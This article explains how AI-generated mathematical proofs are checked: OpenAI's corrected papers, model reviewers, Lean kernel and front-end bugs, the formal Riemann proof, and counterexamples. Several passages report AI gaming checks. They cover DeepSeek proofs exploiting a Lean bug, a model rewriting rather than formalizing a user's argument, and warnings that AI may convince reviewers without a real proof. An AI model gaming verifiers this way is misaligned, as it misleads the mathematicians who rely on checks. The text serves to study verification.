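OpenAI had warned that the papers were at different stages of checking. Not all had formal proofs, and "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to a notice reproduced in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release. On October 7, less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, Retraction Watch reported the next day in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 9, OpenAI had revised 14 other papers to repair proofs, correct statements, clarify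 assumptions and replace an outdated citation, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. A spokesperson said that the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers that can't be repaired.

That makes 17 papers with acknowledged errors out of 722, or 2.4 percent, in the first three days. Only 0.4 percent had to be withdrawn. This is much better than in February, when most of the proofs Litt saw were bogus, and it would be a respectable early error rate for any large collection of manuscripts. But it counts only the errors that somebody found and OpenAI acknowledged in that time, so it misses any in papers that nobody has read yet.

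Reading the 719 remaining papers would take one person more than four years of working days, by a rough estimate based on the second round of First Proof. In that round, 30 graders worked for two days, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. They had at most 40 answers to read, so each answer took an average of at least a day and a half of one person's time. The First Proof problems were also relatively small, with human solutions of no more than eight pages.

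OpenAI could have made its proofs easier to read. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which are already well known. A referee needs the same explanation to find the key lemma. Huiberts accuses OpenAI of failing to attribute ideas properly and of slicing its results thinly across 719 files. The company used an average of three hours of model time on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts, and left much of the work that authors normally do to unpaid readers.

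### Models as reviewers

AI models can do some of the reading. On November 20, 2026, the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had set out to prove the same result, the generalized Riemann hypothesis, without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it. About eight hours later, Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the draft that they had found with the help of different AI models.

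Vakil's note is good evidence that models speed up the search for errors, since nobody can referee 940 pages in eight hours. The note does not establish whether the problems are fatal or whether Masullo can repair them. An expert can check a reported problem without trusting the model, because the report points to a particular lemma. But if a model reads 940 pages and finds nothing, the expert has no particular place to look and has to trust that the model didn't miss anything.

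A model reviewer is a language model that judges whether a proposed proof or counterexample is correct. Developers need such reviewers because their models can produce far more proofs than people can read. The likelihood that an approved proof is correct depends on how often the reviewer passes wrong proofs and on what share of the submitted proofs are correct.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs for open problems and 50 of them are correct. If a reviewer passes 90 percent of the correct proofs and 10 percent of the wrong ones, 45 correct proofs and 95 wrong ones will pass. Only about 32 percent of the proofs that pass are then correct.

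In general, let p be the share of correct proofs at the start, s the share of correct proofs that the reviewer passes and f the share of wrong ones that it passes. The fraction of passed proofs that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

A second reviewer helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would pass 40.5 of the 45 correct proofs on average, but only 9.5 of the 95 wrong ones, which raises the share of correct proofs to 81 percent. The benefit depends heavily on the starting share:

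| Correct before review | Correct after one reviewer | Correct after two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 1% | 8% | 45% |

Model reviewers' mistakes are probably correlated. The models are trained on much the same text, and a reviewer is often the same model that wrote the proof. If a model has learned too strong a version of a theorem, it may use that version in a proof and then accept it in review. At worst, the second reviewer passes everything that the first one passed, and the share of correct proofs stays at 32 percent. If the second reviewer passes only half of the 95 wrong proofs, the share still rises only to 46 percent. Using models from different companies may help, and so may instructing reviewers to look for a counterexample to each lemma, since people can check a counterexample.

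When a developer keeps submitting proofs until one passes, a wrong proof is more likely to be accepted, because the process also selects for mistakes that the reviewer misses. Suppose a model submits ten different wrong proofs for a problem, and the reviewer has a 10 percent chance of passing each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

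Wood similarly warns in a companion essay that, in many cases, it will be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. Model reviewers are still worth using because 140 proofs take far less time to read than 1,000, but somebody has to read the 140 or check them in some other way.

### Proofs that nobody understands yet

When three AI-assisted results came out on November 20, Tao ranked them by how "digested" they were, starting with the most digested. The first was a human-readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. The corresponding Navier–Stokes proof was second. Its strategy is broadly clear and the paper is "technically human-readable", but Tao thought it needed more work to become a professionally written proof. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis was last,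 and existed only as an enormous Lean file.

Tao's order measures how much people have understood, not how likely the results are to be correct, since all three had formal proofs in Lean. The unit distance proof would rank high on such a list, as would the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had made sense of that proof by October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

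Mathematicians disagree about whether to call a result checked when nobody understands it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib have declared full confidence in the Riemann proof, although a written version would run to some 60,000 pages. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but regards this belief as basically an appeal to authority. By a skeptic's strict standard, he does not know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

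That standard is hard to apply consistently. Mathematicians often use theorems whose proofs they have never read, because they trust the referees. Trusting a proof checker is no worse, and it's probably safer for a very long argument, since tired referees can miss errors. If the question is only whether the theorem is true, a result can count as checked before anyone understands it.

Many mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the geometer Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that proofs used to be a good proxy for understanding, because people could hardly produce a proof without understanding. Now that machines can, Sanderson wants mathematicians to reward compelling explanations as they have rewarded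 proofs of open problems.

Understanding a proof also helps people judge the AI. Because people understood the unit distance proof, they could identify its sources, find an easier route and argue about how many hints an expert would have needed. Nobody can do that yet for the Riemann proof as a whole. Tao expects that digesting it will take some time, but notes that people can at least ask its human author.

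## Proofs checked by computer

Mathematicians believe the Riemann proof, which nobody has read in full, because several programs have checked every step. Many less famous AI results also come with Lean code, but "checked in Lean" can mean anything from several independent programs accepting a proof of exactly the right theorem to the code proving only part of the accompanying paper.

### How Lean checks a proof

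A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. This one proves that the sum of two odd numbers is even:

```
theorem odd_add_odd (a b : Nat) :
    (2 * a + 1) + (2 * b + 1) = 2 * (a + b + 1) := by
  omega
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, a and b. The second line contains the statement, which ends at the symbol `:=`. The proof follows and is little more than the word `omega`. `omega` is a tactic, a program that searches for proofs of a certain kind, in this case by simple arithmetic with whole numbers. When `omega` finds a proof, it writes the proof out in tiny steps and passes them to the kernel.

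The kernel is the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. It treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text" in programming, and a proof as an object of that type. It can therefore check a proof by checking its type, much as many programming languages check types and refuse to multiply a number by a word. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes the software that prepares proofs for the kernel as "untrusted by design". If a bug made one of these programs, such as `omega`, produce nonsense, the kernel should reject it. For the same reason, it does not matter whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

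Every proof depends on axioms, statements that people accept without proof. Lean has three standard ones. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects, such as 1/2 and 2/4, as the same object. `Classical.choice` lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection without giving a rule for picking it. Ordinary mathematics uses all three freely. Authors can add other axioms, for example to assume a published theorem that nobody has formalized yet. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Jason Rute (2025) warned that each added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a theorem depends on.

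The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. If an author replaces `omega` with `sorry` in the example, Lean accepts the theorem and prints a warning. It would do the same for the statement 1 = 2. This lets people write the outline of a long proof first and fill in the details later. `sorry` uses an axiom that proves anything, which appears in the list of axioms as `sorryAx`.

That list matters because the blue double check mark that Lean's editor puts next to a finished theorem can mislead. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the mark appears even if the theorem relies on a lemma whose only proof is `sorry`. The mark is enough for everyday work among honest colleagues. But the manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and it recommends much stricter checks for them.

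In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions on Xena for anyone who reads that a proof "is checked in Lean": whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves the formal statement, and whether the proof relies on a bug in the checker. Buzzard knew of no reason to expect OpenAI's October papers to fail these checks, but nobody had yet done all four for many of the papers.

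### The formal statement

If a statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, a mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare it with the informal version easily. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines, and human experts review what goes into it. But its definitions don't cover all of mathematics, so authors have to write the missing ones themselves.

The Hodge conjecture, another of the million-dollar problems, is an extreme case. Buzzard described a draft of its formal statement that relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code, without a proof of the conjecture. A company called Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of Axiom's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of most of the 26 exceptional groups known as sporadic groups. Buzzard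 had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

Buzzard thought the strongest evidence for Axiom's definitions was that the proof worked. If one sporadic group were defined incorrectly, the list would probably be missing a group, and the theorem would be false. But a successful proof is good evidence only against mistakes that make the theorem false. If the definition of "simple group" left out some simple groups, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, so a successful proof wouldn't reveal the mistake.

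More basically, the Lean code for some of OpenAI's October papers does not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counted around 38 such cases among the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, or roughly one in eight. One paper contains a claimed proof by OpenAI's model of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself, but the formal proof does not establish the conjecture.

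A paper that comes with Lean code does not necessarily have a complete formal proof, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formal proofs were finished. Readers can easily miss the difference when a company publishes hundreds of papers at once. Formal proof still seems to have been worth the effort, since none of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had any Lean code.

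In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow pointed out that it is much easier to check the formal statement of a famous conjecture than that of an unknown lemma in a preprint. Many people have an interest in writing and checking the conjecture's formal statement, and they can do so before anyone has a proof. The lemma's only formal statement may come from the same system that wrote the proof, and an average referee would find it very hard to make sure that it matches the lemma in the preprint. Most AI results are more like the lemma than like a famous conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis.

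### Compiling the code

Compiling Lean code means running it through the whole system, so that the tactics produce their proofs and the kernel checks them. A formal proof remains unchecked until somebody does this. Rute noted in December 2025 that many Lean proofs by amateurs and AI models did not compile.

Compiling a short file takes seconds, but AI models have started to write enormous ones. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked Buzzard to look at it. Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling Lean code can run arbitrary programs and could in theory delete a user's files. The computer soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that nobody could make claims about the proof until the code compiled. The company then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory,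 and the code compiled on it.

Anyone may check a formal proof, but few people have the hardware to do so in a case like this. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 2026) mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. The current method of rechecking proofs with independent programs does not work at that size.

Whether a proof compiles also depends on the version of Lean, which changes often. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the owners of a small website checked their own 26 Lean files against Buzzard's questions. Six kernels accepted all of the files, but two no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean. Both were still valid proofs in the older version, so a failure to compile does not always mean that the mathematics is wrong. Thirteen statements on the site also went beyond what the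 files proved, which is a failure of Buzzard's first test.

### Hidden gaps and extra axioms

Code can state a theorem correctly and compile without errors but still not prove it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had this problem in April 2025 with its model DeepSeek-Prover V2. A reader noticed that some proofs in the company's paper were not proofs. They relied on a bug in an old version of Lean, in which a failed search for a useful lemma could fill the gap with `sorry` without warning. The kernel accepted `sorry` as an axiom, as it was designed to. Checking the list of axioms would have exposed the problem immediately, but nobody had done so.

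Errors can also enter a proof that relies on compiled programs. Lean can calculate a result by following the logical definitions step by step, which is safe but can be slow. It can also compile the definitions into an ordinary program, run it and add the answer as an axiom. If the program disagrees with the definitions, the axiom may be false.

The security company Trail of Bits found such a disagreement while experimenting with GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that a basic function for cutting up pieces of text behaved differently in the two methods when given an extremely large number. The function's definition gave an empty result, but the compiled program returned some text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty piece of text equals a nonempty one.

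A single contradiction is enough to prove anything. Suppose a statement P is both true and false. Then "P or Fermat's Last Theorem" is true, because P is true. But P is also false, so Fermat's Last Theorem must be true. Trail of Bits used this argument to produce a "proof" of the theorem that fits on one screen, with blue check marks beside it.

The kernel had no bug here. For this "proof", `#print axioms` lists the three standard axioms and a fourth, whose name shows that the proof trusts a compiled program. The Lean developers merged a partial fix about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days. Harmonic's formal proofs for the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad used the same shortcut, and a Lean developer had to review each use by hand. According to a summary in Rute's discussion, the reviewer found the uses fine but "a bit scary".

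Listing the axioms a proof uses does not show whether the theorem means what it appears to mean. Lean lets authors define new notation and reuse existing names, so an author could define, somewhere in a large library, a function called `riemannZeta` that never equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, so it would be trivially true of this fake one. The theorem would look right to anyone who did not check the definition of `riemannZeta`, and its proof would need no `sorry` or unusual axioms.

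The Lean developers wrote a tool called comparator to prevent this. Somebody trustworthy first writes a short "challenge" file that contains the theorem's statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and imports only trusted libraries. Comparator then compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data, which cannot run any code. Outside the sandbox, it compares this data with the challenge. According to comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, if the tool accepts a proof, the submitted theorem has the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms and has passed the kernel's check. The person who writes the challenge must still get the statement right.

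### Bugs in the kernel

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with help from AI. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. People have tested enormous quantities of numbers without finding an exception.

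Kumar's file had no `sorry`, and the official Lean kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written by Chris Bailey in another programming language. But the proof was worthless, and within three days Kiran Gopinathan had reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

The error was in how the kernel handled nested definitions, such as a tree defined as an object that contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds a simpler definition from each nested one. In some cases, the simpler definition omitted part of the original, and the kernel never checked that part. Somebody could put a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction from it. Lean's normal front end would have caught the expression, but a program can bypass the front end and send definitions directly to the kernel.

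Nanoda did check the expression that the official kernel ignored, but wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated bug, which its developer had already fixed in a newer version. According to de Moura, the proof was built so that the ignored expression was one the old nanoda would accept. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

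The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew harsher conclusions. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), he wrote that he did not know of any case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared keeping full proofs for such checkers to towing a spare car that breaks down together with the first one. He would prefer a smaller kernel. Outside its kernel, Isabelle builds complicated definitions from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in that work can't lead to a contradiction.

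Paulson's complaint about the size of Lean's kernel seems fair, since the bug was in the kind of feature that Isabelle leaves out. But the case against independent checkers weakened within days. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean team search the official kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The system found several more mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. A false proof has to get past every checker, which the Collatz file did only because somebody was running an old version of one of them.

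Since then, the Lean team has released checkers that come with proofs of their own. The main one is con-leche, which Claude wrote under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. It comes with a formal proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. If set theory is free of contradictions, con-leche's algorithm cannot accept a proof of a false statement. This guarantee is partly circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's own proof. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also introduce an error. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, producing a second verified checker called con-ron.

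In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. DeepSeek's proofs did exploit a bug, but it was in Lean's front end, not its kernel. A model could learn to do this without intending to deceive if its training rewards every proof that Lean accepts. This is a good reason to check AI proofs strictly, even if no model has yet attacked the kernel unprompted.

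### The Riemann proof

The proof Alpöge released on November 20, 2026 consists of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that it contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The Lean and Mathlib communities put it through all four of Buzzard's tests before certifying it.

The formal statement was easy to obtain because Mathlib already contained one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it 16 months earlier in a journal paper, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have adapted it to suit this proof. Under this statement, every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even number. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which Riemann's conjecture leaves out. The number 1 needs an exception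 because the zeta function has no value there, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

Alpöge's final file also contains four theorems on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Maier notes that they cover only Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to the zeta function. Mathematicians often use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much wider families of functions, and the proof does not settle those cases.

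The code compiled without errors, and dozens of people reported compiling it and obtaining the same exported proof. Andrew Sutherland, who documented one set of checks in detail, also confirmed that the Mathlib files behind the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored definition of the zeta function in Mathlib itself. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors.

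To check whether the code proved the right statement, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the one in that file. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no `sorry` and does not rely on a compiled program for any step.

Several checkers then checked the proof itself. The table's details come from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), except for con-ron's result, which the Lean and Mathlib communities reported.

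| Checker | Relation to the official kernel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official Lean kernel | The same program | Accepted all 175,187 compiled files |
| lean4lean | Separate program that follows its design closely | Accepted all compiled files, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| nanoda | Written independently in Rust | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Written in Lean, with a formal proof of consistency | Accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes |
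| con-ron | Rust translation of con-leche | Accepted the exported proof |

Some of these checkers are less independent than others. The July bug also affected lean4lean because its treatment of nested definitions was copied from the official kernel. Claude helped find the Riemann proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks, which might worry a very suspicious reader. Nanoda best addresses this concern because Bailey wrote it independently, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the exported proof and run the checkers.

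The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest Lean release could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof. The joint statement of November 21 lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but according to Maier, that run was still going the next morning and Buzzard had said he was waiting for the full comparator run. By then, the official kernel had accepted all the compiled files one by one, and other kernels had accepted the whole export, so confidence in the proof depended little on the unfinished runs.

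The proof could be wrong only if several different programs, including two that have themselves been formally proved correct, all had errors that happened to let the same 17 million lines pass. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance "anything is fishy here is approximately zero", which seems right.

Alpöge published only a four-page note with the code, so there is no full written proof that could differ from the Lean version. Rubinstein has started to write one for the zeta function, with the help of several AI models. The second draft has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it fully proves. Even a correct Lean proof cannot guarantee that the argument in such a written version is correct.

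### When the paper and the formal proof differ

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution both as a paper and as a formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the formal proof does not necessarily confirm OpenAI's paper.

They start with a much simpler theorem, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Suppose somebody argues that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative, so p(x) is too. The factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) is 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

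Bastounis and colleagues gave this bad proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a version in Lean. The model returned a correct proof that used the right factorization, p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1. Lean correctly accepted this proof, so the theorem now has a formal proof, but the written proof is still wrong. Someone who knew only that the Lean version compiles might have thought the written proof was right.

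The model solved the mathematical problem but did not formalize that particular argument, which the user had asked it to do. This is easy to explain if the model is optimizing for code that Lean accepts, revising each version until it passes. It then has to replace any step in the written proof that is wrong, and replacing a step that is right but awkward to formalize may be quicker than formalizing it. Lean can't detect either change because it checks only the code, not whether the code follows the written proof.

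#### Four derivatives or five

One estimate in the Navier–Stokes paper differs from the closest one in the Lean code. It concerns smooth functions F of two variables that repeat with period 1 in each direction and have an average of zero. Let N be the derivative in a certain fixed direction, and let N⁻¹ be its inverse. The estimate bounds the size of N⁻¹F and its derivatives in terms of the size of F and its derivatives.

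Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r can take. The estimate in the paper is

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

and the corresponding estimate in the Lean code is

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. To control m derivatives of N⁻¹F, the paper needs four additional derivatives of F and the Lean code needs five. The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more.

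The difference comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series. Any such F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives multiplies each wave by up to about |k|ᵐ. Undoing N means dividing by a number that can be as small as about 1/|k|, which multiplies the wave by up to about |k| again. The resulting terms shrink like 1/|k|³. There are about r frequencies at distance roughly r from zero, so the total is comparable to the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite.

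The Lean proof instead uses a series whose terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴. That series also has a finite sum, but getting the extra factor requires a fifth derivative. By the calculation above, four derivatives are enough, so the paper's estimate appears to be right, and the Lean estimate just uses one more derivative than necessary. The functions have infinitely many derivatives anyway, and the formal proof reaches its final theorem with the weaker estimate.

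A second, more substantial mismatch is in the argument that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds a term involving pressure using one measure of the difference between the two velocities. The corresponding bound in Lean also depends on how quickly that difference changes in space, and neither bound easily replaces the other. The paper cites a theorem from the literature at this point, while the Lean proof avoids it. Using the theorem in Lean without extra axioms would require a formal proof of it, which may be why the model took another route.

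#### What the mismatch casts doubt on

The mismatch does not cast doubt on the Navier–Stokes theorem, because Lean checked a complete proof of it, whether or not the same proof appears in the paper. The examples are differences between the two arguments, not errors in either. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they state that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is right.

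The formal proof differs from the paper's proof in at least two places, so it does not establish that every lemma in the paper is correct. A mathematician can rely on Lean for the final theorem, but anyone who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in other work has to check the paper's proof of it or settle for the Lean version. OpenAI described its code as formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper, which is accurate for the main theorem but not for this estimate.

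Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that faithful translation is extremely hard in general, because a system has to resolve the text's ambiguities. They show that this can be harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do in every case. But this result concerns the worst texts that anyone could write, so we can infer little from it about a typical mathematics paper, whose author wants readers to understand it.

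Their examples suggest that the practical problem is more manageable. They told GPT-6 Astra which estimates worried them, and in each case the model took a little over three minutes to describe the differences between the paper and the code. They then had to check its findings by hand, which they call delicate and highly time-consuming. Models can help, though finding mismatches without being told where to look is harder.

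This matters beyond OpenAI's paper because ordinary mathematicians have started to formalize their own work with AI. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can follow. Mathematicians who do this will learn whether their theorems are true. To learn whether their written proofs are also correct, they have to compare the written and formal proofs lemma by lemma and determine whether the model made each change for convenience or because the original step was wrong.

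## Conjectures refuted by counterexample

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a formula on X that refutes the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials that dates from 1939. The post was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that other people had verified the formula by the next morning in London. They could do so quickly because it is a counterexample that takes about a page of algebra to check, whereas Alpöge's later proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes 17 million lines of code.

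### Easy to check, hard to find

Most conjectures claim something about every object of some kind, so a single counterexample refutes them. People only need to check the counterexample, however it was found, so they don't have to trust the model that proposed it.

Finding a counterexample can be much harder than checking one. To check the counterexample to Euler's conjecture about fifth powers, you only need to compute five fifth powers and add four of them. The sum and the remaining fifth power are both 61,917,364,224. But there are about 18 million ways to choose four positive whole numbers below 144, and the people who ran the search in 1966 couldn't know which would work, or whether any would. Computers have since become much faster. Aragon's *One Tiny Map* describes a program that rediscovered the counterexample in 3.5 seconds.

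### Ways of searching

It is false that any group of five people contains three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. A specialist would probably refute this at once by putting the five in a ring, where each person knows only the two neighbours. The ring is one of the standard examples that people who study such networks, or graphs, try first. Other fields have their own standard examples. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, quotes Ryan O'Donnell's advice to test conjectures about Boolean functions, which turn several yes-or-no inputs into one yes or no, on a short list of familiar functions that includes majority vote and the "dictator", which copies a single input.

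Someone who doesn't think of the ring can try every possible network. Five people form 10 pairs, and each pair either know each other or don't, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 networks. Twelve of them refute the claim. With 20 people there are more than 10⁵⁷ networks, far too many to try one by one. A solver can handle larger cases by ruling out many networks at a time. For example, if three people all know one another, it can discard every network that contains those three links.

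AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches through programs instead. A language model rewrites programs that build candidates, another program scores the candidates, and the programs with the best scores go into the next round. For the claim about five people, the score could be the number of trios who are all acquaintances or all strangers, and a candidate that scored zero would be a counterexample. This works when better scores tend to lead towards a solution, which they often don't. Four fifth powers whose sum misses another fifth power by 1 are not a counterexample to Euler's conjecture, and small changes to the numbers are unlikely to produce one.

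Mathematicians also use such tools to test an idea before they try to prove it. Dahlgren's *AI for mathematics* quotes a mathematician who used AlphaEvolve while working on a bound for an integral. AI tools were mainly useful there for quickly confirming that the planned approach was numerically plausible.

A language model can also propose constructions itself, much as a mathematician would. Gowers describes eight general methods and expects current models to be well suited to four of them:

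- trying standard examples
- picking an object at random and showing that it probably works
- showing that all but a negligible set of objects work
- building an object piece by piece so that each piece satisfies one more condition

These methods are familiar from the literature, or they reward a searcher who can afford many failures.

Gowers thinks people may still have an advantage with three others. One is to leave most of the object unspecified, start proving that it works, and let the proof reveal what the object must be like. Another is to try to prove the conjecture and look for a counterexample to the step that resists. The third is to make a guess, diagnose what is wrong with it and make a better one. In all three, the searcher has to judge whether an approach is getting anywhere. (Gowers makes no such prediction for the eighth method, which combines standard examples by taking products,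 quotients or limits.)

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a point and computes each coordinate of a new point with a polynomial. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it.

The Jacobian determinant is a number computed from a map's partial derivatives. For real coordinates, its absolute value is the factor by which the map scales the volume of a tiny region around a point. In the example, the determinant is 1 everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture says that if a polynomial map from n-dimensional complex space to itself has the same nonzero determinant everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. Ludwig Kraus proposed a version of the conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller gave it its current form in 1939, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

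A nonzero determinant guarantees that a map keeps nearby points apart, but the map may still send two distant points to the same place. On a spiral staircase with the sun directly overhead, neighbouring steps cast separate shadows, but a step one full turn higher casts its shadow on the same spot. Keller's conjecture implies that a polynomial map with a constant nonzero determinant never sends two points to the same place. The famous 20th-century mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among those who published or announced faulty proofs of the conjecture, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*.

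Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To see that it merges points, start with (0, 0, −1/4). Every term that contains x or y vanishes, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). Now take (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so

F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

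F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The two points land in the same place, so no map of any kind can undo F.

It remains to check the determinant. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls this "a tedious but simple calculus exercise". A substitution removes most of the tedium. For x ≠ 0, let s = 1/x, t = y + 1/x and r = F₃. The map then becomes

F₁ = t² + st − rt³

F₂ = 4t + 2s − 3rt²

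F₃ = r

By the chain rule, the determinant of F is the product of the determinants of two steps. Going from (x, y, z) to (s, t, r) gives x. Going from there to (F₁, F₂, F₃) gives

t(4 − 6rt) − 2(2t + s − 3rt²) = −2s

The product is −2sx, which equals −2 because s = 1/x. The determinant is a polynomial that equals −2 wherever x ≠ 0, so it equals −2 everywhere. F therefore meets the conjecture's condition but violates its conclusion.

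The same substitution shows why F merges points. Eliminating s leaves a cubic equation for t:

rt³ − 2t² + F₂t − 2F₁ = 0

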